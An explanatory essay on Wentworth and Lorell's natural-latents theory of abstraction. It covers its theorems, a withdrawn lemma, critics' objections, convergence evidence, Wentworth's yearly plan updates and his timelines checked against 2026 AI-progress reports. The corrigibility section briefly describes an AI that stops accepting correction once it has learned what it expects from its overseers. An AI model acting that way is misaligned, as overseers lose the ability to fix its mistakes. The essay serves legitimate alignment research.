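The main theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines every variable satisfying redundancy. To prove the exact case, let $R$ be redundant, so that $R = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$, and let $\Lambda$ be any mediator. Given any value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But these two are always equal. If $R$ takes some value with probability $p$ given $\Lambda$, the chance that both functions take it is $p$ because they are equal and $p^2$ because they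 are independent. So $p = p^2$, which means $p$ is 0 or 1 and $\Lambda$ determines $R$.

It follows that if two latents are both natural for the same $X_1$ and $X_2$, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they label their values. The theorem also holds approximately, which is the main advance over the earlier work. With two observables, the errors simply add:

$$H(R \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(R \mid X_1) + H(R \mid X_2).$$

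Here $H(R \mid \Lambda)$ is how many bits of uncertainty about $R$ remain once you know $\Lambda$. The first term on the right measures how far $\Lambda$ falls short of mediation, and the other two measure how far $R$ falls short of redundancy.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a die of unknown bias, rolled 1,000 times. $X_1$ is the first 500 rolls and $X_2$ is the second 500. Mediation holds exactly, because once you know the bias, the first half does not help you predict the second. Redundancy holds approximately, because you can estimate the bias from either half. If the die lands on six a quarter of the time, the estimate will typically be within about two percentage points of 25%. The natural latent is therefore the bias to a reasonable precision. The rolls have to be grouped because nobody can estimate the bias from a single roll.

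A similar example with a coin shows that the level of precision also matters. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000, the same side will nearly always come up more often in both batches. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, and by the inequality, knowing the bias leaves no more than that. But the majority is not a natural latent, because "mostly heads" is too coarse to account for the second batch having about 900 heads when the first has 900.

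### Translation between two minds

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to two reasoners. Alice thinks of a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers equally well with a large neural network. If a researcher finds activity inside the network that makes the two halves of the series independent, that activity must encode the die's bias, even though nobody built the concept into the network. Anything in the network that the researcher can estimate from either half alone must be a function of the bias.

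The translation theorem in *Natural Latents* assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, that they agree on how to divide what they observe into those two parts, and that each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part is the main theorem. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent. It satisfies mediation, since once you know $X_1$, learning it again adds nothing. The same is true of $X_2$, so Alice's latent has to be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

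This partly answers the Pointers Problem. Suppose the woman's idea of her oak's health is a natural latent for its leaves and bark. Then an AI that makes the same predictions about both as she does, and has some internal variable that explains the connection between them, must have the information she calls health.

But the "only if" step also shows how weak the guarantee can be. If Bob's latent is a copy of the first 500 rolls, the theorem guarantees only that someone could calculate the bias from them. Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised this problem about the earlier results. A one-way function can scramble a message so that it keeps all its information but would take an impractical amount of computation to recover, and results about quantities of information don't distinguish the scrambled version from the readable one. Wentworth agreed, and said in 2023 that representation was now his main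 concern. The 2025 theorem is still about quantities of information, so it doesn't address the difference a commenter on the talk had pointed out between having information and being able to use it.

The assumption of equal predictions is also hard to satisfy. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* noted that AIs can learn from data that people can't use, and Wentworth and Lorell replied that the two minds need to agree only about $X_1$ and $X_2$. That helps when the AI's extra knowledge is about something else. But an AI that understands fungi will probably predict the leaves and bark better than the woman does, so the theorem would not apply as stated.

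### The withdrawn theorem and its replacement

An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, used a weaker form of redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell required only that $X_1$ and $X_2$ contain the same information about the latent, not that either one determine it. A commenter gave the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose bumps. If you know the mirror is foggy, you may learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know what the temperature is. These weaker latents, called stochastic, can also contain irrelevant noise. You can attach a coin flip to any of them and still meet the conditions, so the translation result needed an extra assumption to exclude such cases.

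In August 2025, after about four months' work and the offer of a \$500 prize, Wentworth and Lorell announced their result in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They argued that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does an approximate deterministic one, the stronger kind, which either part alone approximately determines. In the bathroom example, that latent might be whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog, provided goose bumps appear over about the same range.

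The proof relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Under the lemma, if you replace the latent with a new one sampled from its distribution given $X_2$ alone, the resulting error is at most nine times the original. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake. The lemma's proof shrank all the errors toward zero and then used an approximation that is valid only when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1. But the shrinking multiplied both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio never changed. Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. Wentworth and Lorell then found that a variation of it could make the error grow by an arbitrarily large factor, so the lemma fails for any constant.

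While checking the counterexample, the two authors thought there was a more than 80% chance that it was fatal to a large part of their theory. It turned out to do less damage. The translation theorem survived because it deals directly with latents that satisfy the stronger condition, but the authors could no longer be sure that such latents exist wherever the weaker kind does.

In August 2026, Lorell restored that assurance with a new proof. He developed it over about a month with AI models and checked it with the proof assistant Lean. The proof shows that for any finite $X_1$ and $X_2$, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Others have reduced the factor to 96 and extended the result to any number of observables. The best possible factor is at least 1.948, and numerical experiments suggest it is near 2.

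The size of the factor matters in practice. A constant, which contains no information, satisfies redundancy perfectly, and its mediation error is the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. With a factor of 96 and a stochastic latent whose total error is 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees a latent better than a constant only if the two parts share more than 0.96 bits. One of the people improving the bound doubted that the problem was especially important to the wider agenda. The theorem matters mainly as a foundation, and its proof is so far too complicated to give much insight.

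Wentworth and Lorell have also produced a version for Solomonoff inductors, idealized reasoners that treat every computer program as a possible explanation of their data. This version measures information by program length instead of probability. A reviewer was encouraged that the idea did not depend on one mathematical framework, but noted that the post lacked a rigorous example of such a latent.

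### Which concepts does the theory cover?

The definitions depend on how you divide the world into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe two particles that are always on the same side of zero. If the variables are the two positions, you can learn the side from either one. If they are the midpoint and the separation, which physicists use just as often, you can learn it only from the midpoint, and the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, so the world has a preferred division into nearby regions, and no creature's senses would mix distant regions. Jenner doubted this, because the center of mass of many particles is a reasonable variable and mixes all of them. The 2025 theorem does not settle the matter, because it assumes that the two minds agree on the division.

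Soares had a related complaint about the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which describes the mathematical form that probabilities take when a small summary of the data is enough. He thought the theorem assumed what most needed explaining, which is why the world contains so many small summaries that you can calculate from what is in front of you. Wentworth conceded that this was a large gap. The theory of natural latents turns the assumption into an explicit condition, redundancy, which requires that you can work out the latent from each part. The theory still doesn't explain how often real systems meet this condition.

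Some concepts, such as humor and love, seem to depend on the minds that hold them. Nothing in the physics of a joke makes it funny, so an alien intelligence might have no use for humor. The best reply is that people are part of the AI's environment. If two large audiences in separate rooms hear the same recording of a comedian, their laughter will be similar, largely because of how funny such people find the routine, and you can estimate that from either room. An AI that predicts human behavior would have good reason to represent this, but as a fact about people, without finding anything funny itself. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* stresses that an AI must build its own goals on such a concept, not just keep track of it as something humans believe in.

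What a mind cares about also affects which categories it finds useful. On AXRP, Daniel Filan raised the example of whales, which people used to call fish. Wentworth answered that concepts are clusters with fuzzy edges, and that whales belong partly to the fish cluster. That cluster is still the better guide to their body shape, while the mammal cluster is better for metabolism and genetics. This explains whales well, but it makes the choice of concept depend on the question someone is asking. The reviewer of the Solomonoff version similarly argued that agents will pay most attention to the features that matter for their decisions, which this mathematics leaves out.

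Another objection is that there may be too many kinds of concept for one formula. Soares expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would also include a vast number of other natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which of them it used. Charlie Steiner, another critic, worried about many nearly identical abstractions. The uniqueness result partly addresses this, since a given pair of observables has at most one natural latent, apart from relabeling, but there are vastly many pairs to choose from.

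Wentworth acknowledged in 2022 that his framework could not handle mathematical concepts such as groups. He and Lorell later wrote that everyday concepts like cars and trees would need structures built from several latents. The two conditions are therefore better understood as part of a theory of concepts than as a complete one, and the theorems do not yet cover the examples that motivated them.

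### Do different networks converge?

The hypothesis is ultimately an empirical claim, and Chan, Lang and Jenner found mixed evidence for it in a 2023 survey. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But some features appear in one network and not in another, and separate training runs of the language model BERT generalized differently to new tasks. In one 2023 experiment, networks learning the multiplication rules of mathematical groups arrived at different representations, even with the same architecture and order of training data. Chan, Lang and Jenner were also concerned that Wentworth had run no major experiments. He replied that he ran experiments when they would help him find the right theory, and had made some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits.

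By 2025, *Natural Latents* more confidently described convergence as largely the default outcome. Its evidence includes the success of merging separately trained networks and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues of similarities between modern networks' representations. Merging is the weaker evidence, because it usually combines versions of one original network. Also, networks trained on human text and photographs learn from data that people have already organized by their own concepts, so agreement among these networks does not show that the physical world alone would produce those concepts.

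Ziyin and Chuang explain the strongest theoretical result, a 2025 proof about deep linear networks, which are very simple networks whose layers only multiply and add. Two such networks of different widths and depths, trained on different data with SGD, end up with the same representation in every pair of layers, up to a rotation. Most of the solutions with the lowest possible error do not have this property, so the agreement comes from the training method. This fits poorly with the talk, which used the typical solution to explain what training finds. Ziyin and Chuang also identify at least six ways the agreement can break down.

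Agreement up to a rotation is also weaker than sharing concepts. A rotation preserves the distances between examples but can mix directions, so a direction that represents "healthy" in one network may correspond to a blend of several directions in another. Wentworth and Lorell suggested testing their theory more directly by searching datasets for sets of three variables in which conditioning on any one makes the other two independent. Any such set contains a stochastic natural latent, so by Lorell's 2026 theorem there must also be a deterministic one, which researchers can look for.

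## Wentworth's later progress reports compared with the talk

Wentworth left timelines out of the talk, but shortly before it, in a late-2021 post called *The Plan*, he had guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, was a median of 10 to 15 years away. He also gave his alignment strategy a better than even chance of working before AI kills everyone. He has posted an update around the end of every year since, so readers can check the agenda against his own predictions.

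Wentworth's original strategy was to resolve basic confusions about agents and then build an AI that learns human values and optimizes for them. Much of his optimism came from expecting that, within about five years, alignment researchers would go from not knowing what questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools. At the very least, he expected to have a workable approach himself.

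He thought the key tool might be a thermometer for abstractions, a program that extracts the natural abstractions from a trained network or a simulated environment. Researchers could use it to measure, for example, whether a network has a concept of a tree. He hoped to have efficient algorithms for this in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

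### Theory and practice

A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth said his private estimate had been more optimistic. He had expected the plan to take about eight years, with three for the core concepts and five for crossing the theory-practice gap, which means turning a correct theory into a method that works on real systems. He thought the first year had been on schedule or slightly ahead.

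The algorithms had not appeared, though. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules, but it "basically did not work". A test on an image-generating network went quite well. Theoretical work had progressed faster than Wentworth expected, and practical work slightly slower. He said this pattern can be a sign that a theory is losing contact with reality, but he thought the difference was still too small to worry about.

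Wentworth later explained that the successful test used a small network trained on handwritten digits, and that he had counted it as a success if he could move anything in the picture in any natural way. In late 2023 and early 2024, he and Lorell tried to build something more ambitious, an image editor that changed natural latents inside a standard image generator so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. To save time, they took the easiest and crudest option at every step, hoping it would either work or fail in a way they could learn from.

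After three or four months the editor did not work well, and they had learned very little. They called the project "a pretty major mistake". Wentworth also said the results were about as good as those of the earlier test, and that only the standard had risen. The later network was harder to work with, so that comparison may hide some progress. But it gives little evidence that the theory of natural latents, developed by Wentworth between the two tests, made the practical work easier. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid mechanics, where it might have replaced the summary quantities engineers now choose by hand, also produced nothing notable.

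The theory is also behind the private schedule, which had the core concepts in place by late 2024. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth described natural latents as a major foothold, arguably the only rigorous one so far, and said that he and Lorell did not know what the next one would look like. The good progress he reported in 2022 included a proof about the mathematical form of natural abstractions, which he planned to turn into algorithms next. A year later he had moved on to natural latents because the earlier mathematics did not handle approximation well. It is hard to estimate the speed of theoretical work when it isn't yet clear which results will last.

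### Corrigibility as a possible target

In the talk, the target was human values. The 2022 update added corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and help its overseers fix its mistakes.

Wentworth had mostly ignored corrigibility because he doubted that it was a single coherent concept. To him, lists of what a corrigible AI should do looked like a "grab-bag of tricks", and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had found its attempts to formalize the concept incompatible with maximizing expected utility. He also thought that an AI with human values would be somewhat corrigible anyway, because people want AIs to be corrigible.

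A conversation with Yudkowsky led Wentworth to reverse this last argument. If people value corrigibility, anyone expressing human values mathematically must also express corrigibility. Wentworth went back to MIRI's results and found only one real barrier: an AI that accepts correction because it is unsure what people want will stop accepting correction once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them. He thought this showed a mistake in how the researchers had set up the AI's goals, and that there were probably ways around the barrier.

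He also found an argument by Yudkowsky that corrigibility might have a simple core. An AI that knows it makes mistakes would want any AI it builds to let it correct them, and so might an alien in the same position. One commenter thought this was circular, because if corrigibility is not a natural concept, an AI would align its successor in some other way, perhaps by giving it the right values directly, and other minds would have no common pattern to discover.

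The commenter's point is fair, and Wentworth claimed only that corrigibility might be a natural concept. He now thought researchers should find out which targets an AI's internal concepts can express. This is an improvement on the talk. If corrigibility has a simple core, it takes far fewer bits to specify than human values, and nobody has to decide whose upbringing the AI should reconstruct. The change did not affect Wentworth's daily work, because he thought either target would require a theory of abstraction.

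### Why work on abstraction first?

He defended that choice at length in *The Plan − 2023 Version*. Wentworth looks for problems that would block many different plans, rather than trying to carry out one particular plan, because he thinks those problems will probably also block plans nobody has thought of. His example is a researcher in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier. Nobody yet knows the right design, but fast prototyping and good ways of visualizing electric fields would help with almost any design.

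Abstraction appears to be such a problem in several areas. For example, a theory of agents should let researchers find anything in a physical simulation that copies itself, as a bacterium does. The copy won't match the original atom for atom, so Wentworth estimated that 80% of the difficulty is defining what counts as a copy.

He also had some experimental evidence, from testing a much simplified version of a common proposal for learning an agent's goals. The proposal is to find a part of the world that behaves like an agent and then infer what it wants. Wentworth searched for a basic probabilistic model inside a set of equations that describe how *E. coli* respond to nearby chemicals. The calculation was extremely unstable because the requirements left too much undetermined. He concluded that people rely on further constraints when they recognize an agent, and that one of them is probably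 that the agent's internal variables correspond to real things, which leads back to the Pointers Problem.

By 2023 Wentworth hoped for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in any trained or evolved system tend to match natural abstractions in its environment. Interpretability researchers often start by assuming that single neurons, or directions in a network's activity, are the units that represent concepts, but many of these units respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth attributes this to the choice of unit, and the theorem would show which units to use.

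The match between an AI's concept and a person's would not have to be exact. Suppose $U$ measures what people want, $\tilde U$ is the AI's version, and the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If the AI chooses $\tilde x$, the best outcome by its own measure, and $x^*$ is the best by ours, then

$$U(\tilde x) \ge \tilde U(\tilde x) - \varepsilon \ge \tilde U(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(x^*) - 2\varepsilon .$$

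People lose at most $2\varepsilon$, but only if the approximation is good everywhere, including in situations nobody has tested. A concept that is accurate in ordinary cases but badly wrong in strange ones is dangerous, because strong optimization tends to find the strange ones.

Wentworth gives mutual information as an example of a definition that works everywhere. Even if an engineer makes sure that a device's radio leakage has zero correlation with its secret signals, an adversary could still recover information about them. If a signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks its square, the correlation is zero, but the adversary learns about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits in each signal. If the mutual information were zero, even the most clever adversary could learn nothing about the signals from the leakage.

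### Retargeting the search

The 2023 version also describes how such a theory would produce an aligned AI. Researchers would find the AI's general problem-solving process, search the AI's concepts for a good target, and write that target into the process. Wentworth calls this "retargeting the search". The plan assumes that powerful AIs will contain a general-purpose search with something like a replaceable goal.

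A commenter on the 2025 update thought this misdescribed minds. The commenter said people's values are spread among their habits, drives, principles and the social world around them, with no clear boundary between what someone values and what they understand. The commenter expected the first AGI to be similar, and thought rewriting its values would be about as hard as building a new mind.

Another commenter replied that people can plan for goals they do not have. If you imagine wanting to corner the market in tulips, your plan will be nearly as good as the plans you make for your real goals. On short timescales, a person's ability to plan is therefore largely separate from what they want. Good problem solvers also keep breaking problems into smaller ones, so their planning machinery has to accept new goals all the time. An edit that just kept someone inside the hypothetical would redirect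 a lot of problem-solving power. The commenter noted that current methods for aligning AIs seem to work a little like this, by getting a model to play a role and stay in it.

The first commenter accepted this for about ten minutes of work but not for a lifetime. If a clever person were going to spend 50 years alone on an island with plenty of food, you might try to edit them at the start so that they would spend much of that time on one problem in number theory. Sooner or later they would ask why they were doing it. You can't remove the tendency to ask such questions, because people need it to decide which special cases and related problems to study. You could implant a false memory that someone will reward them for the answer, but if you can make that convincing, you could probably arrange a real reward. You could make them fascinated by the problem, but this is only plausible if it is already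 close to their interests.

After some hours of thought, the commenter became slightly more optimistic about retargeting a mind toward well-defined research problems, as long as losing about 90% of its effort was acceptable.

The tulip argument shows that minds can contain retargetable search. But the plan also requires a target that lasts while the AI learns and changes, and the objection is stronger on this point. Both sides argue mostly from human examples, and an AI might keep its goals in a more convenient form. Wentworth treats this as an open question. He thinks that even if AIs contain no general-purpose search, the theorem would still remove the main obstacle to powerful interpretability.

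### The field did not converge

In 2022 Wentworth thought the shared approach he had predicted was emerging. Several theorists had converged on roughly the same problem of matching an AI's concepts to the world, and interpretability research was growing quickly. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would mainly be working on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

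At the end of 2024 he wrote that he had largely given up hope of a shared paradigm, and that his probability of a good outcome had fallen to "definitely below 50%". The event's failure to happen does not refute a 40% forecast. The five-year forecast from 2021, which did more to support his original odds, runs until the end of 2026. If he and Lorell are still looking for the next foothold, he has not reached his fallback, a workable approach of his own, either. The *Natural Abstractions* entry in a directory of AI safety research lists an estimate of one to ten people working full-time on the subject.

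Wentworth thought most interpretability researchers were making a mistake by focusing on language models. He argued that text has already passed through human concepts, while pixels have a simpler relationship to the trees and people he wants to understand. Several of them answered that photographs are messy, that text corresponds more naturally to the concepts people use, and that networks should learn from both according to much the same laws. The choice depends on the question. Image networks are better for finding out which patterns in the physical world become concepts, since text already contains part of the answer. The critics' argument seems right for studying how networks store what they have learned.

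Wentworth and Lorell estimated that, without the field's help, they would have to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. Wentworth thought this was possible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. A commenter on the 2025 update saw little sign of such a pace and blamed their method. The commenter argued that they were jumping from a few examples to a general theory when they should have been building gradually from many particular cases.

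They do use particular cases. For example, they regularly ask how the mathematics would apply to a simulated solid object when the computer represents it as linked particles, as a grid of cells that light up where the object is, or as a mesh whose points keep changing. A good theory should find the same object each time. But these exercises test a general formula, while the commenter wanted a detailed study of many individual concepts first.

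### What remained at the end of 2025

The 2025 update divides the remaining work into two lines. One starts from the environment and studies which properties of physical systems make some abstractions better than others. For example, collisions in a gas make energy and temperature better abstractions than others. Most of Wentworth's results belong to this line. Natural latents can also help divide a system into components, such as a circuit into wires and transistors.

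He listed four gaps in this line of work:

- Engineers and scientists usually draw complicated systems as boxes joined by lines, and nobody has proved whether every good high-level description can take this form.
- The theory identifies what information matters but says much less about how to represent it.
- It may pick out pressure, volume and temperature as the right variables for a gas, but it doesn't supply the law that relates them.
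- There is no efficient way to go back down and generate a realistic arrangement of molecules from the high-level description.

The second gap is the representation problem that Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised. It is the most important gap for retargeting, because nobody can edit a concept without knowing what form it takes in the network.

A commenter suggested that diagrams may be common because people can follow only a few causes at once. If so, they reflect human attention more than nature, and an AI might not need them. The commenter's example was methanol, which freezes at −98°C. No diagram explains why it doesn't freeze at −96°C, because too many interactions contribute, so chemists run a simulation and draw a diagram of the program instead. Another commenter thought that rules of thumb could explain the freezing point to within about ten degrees, which suggests that the simple descriptions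 are real but approximate.

The other line starts from minds. Researchers would train several kinds of network on images or video of the physical world, look for internal structures the networks share, and use those to learn what the natural abstractions are. Ideally they would discover how networks store patterns without first knowing what the patterns are. Wentworth considers this line much less developed. Singular learning theory gives him a picture of what learning is, but he has no result on how networks come to represent structure in the environment.

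### His timelines and the record to December 2026

When Wentworth revised his odds at the end of 2024, he also described two scenarios for AI progress. They differed in whether reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, would reach "criticality", perhaps with the next generation of underlying model. By this he meant the ability to improve themselves autonomously and in more than narrow ways. His median guess was that they would not reach it and that the excitement about them was "very overblown", but he wasn't very confident.

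If he was right, AGI still needed about one more advance as large as the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. In that case, he thought ten years was a reasonable estimate and an AI winter, a collapse in enthusiasm and funding, was likely within about a year. If he was wrong, he thought criticality was probably two to three years away, between late 2026 and late 2027.

The winter did not come. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the latest measurements by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's original results, this length doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable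 Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, beginning around the 2024 release of reasoning models, which Wentworth thought people were overrating.

There is also evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarized the results as tentatively attributing about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic also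 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

None of this amounts to criticality as Wentworth defined it, because the gains are clearest where a computer can check the answer. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

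So Wentworth's narrow guess that these models would not reach criticality has not yet failed, but his view that the excitement was overblown has. The lack of a winter so far is also evidence against his ten-year scenario. For illustration, if he gave that scenario a 60% probability, and a winter by now had a two-thirds chance under it and no chance under the faster scenario, the lack of a winter would lower the 60% to about 33%. His older forecast from December 2022, which gave a 20–30% chance of AGI in about five years, looks better because it left more room for what has happened since.

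In his original plan, Wentworth wrote in 2021 that he would change strategy only when AGI was 18 to 24 months away, and would then put together the best available method from whatever he understood by that time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The time to switch has already passed on that forecast, though it may be some way off on Naam's figures.

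By the end of 2025 Wentworth planned to keep working on foundations until "very late in the game" and to hand some of the work to AI if time was short. He expected human understanding to remain the main limit, because someone has to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. In 2023 he had illustrated this with a comedy sketch in which a more capable expert would not help the client much, because the client asks for seven perpendicular red lines, some in green ink.

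The evidence from 2026 mostly supports him on this. AI models helped Lorell replace the withdrawn proof about natural latents. A computer can check a proof, but there is no similar check for choosing what to prove next, and the search for the next foothold consists largely of such choices.
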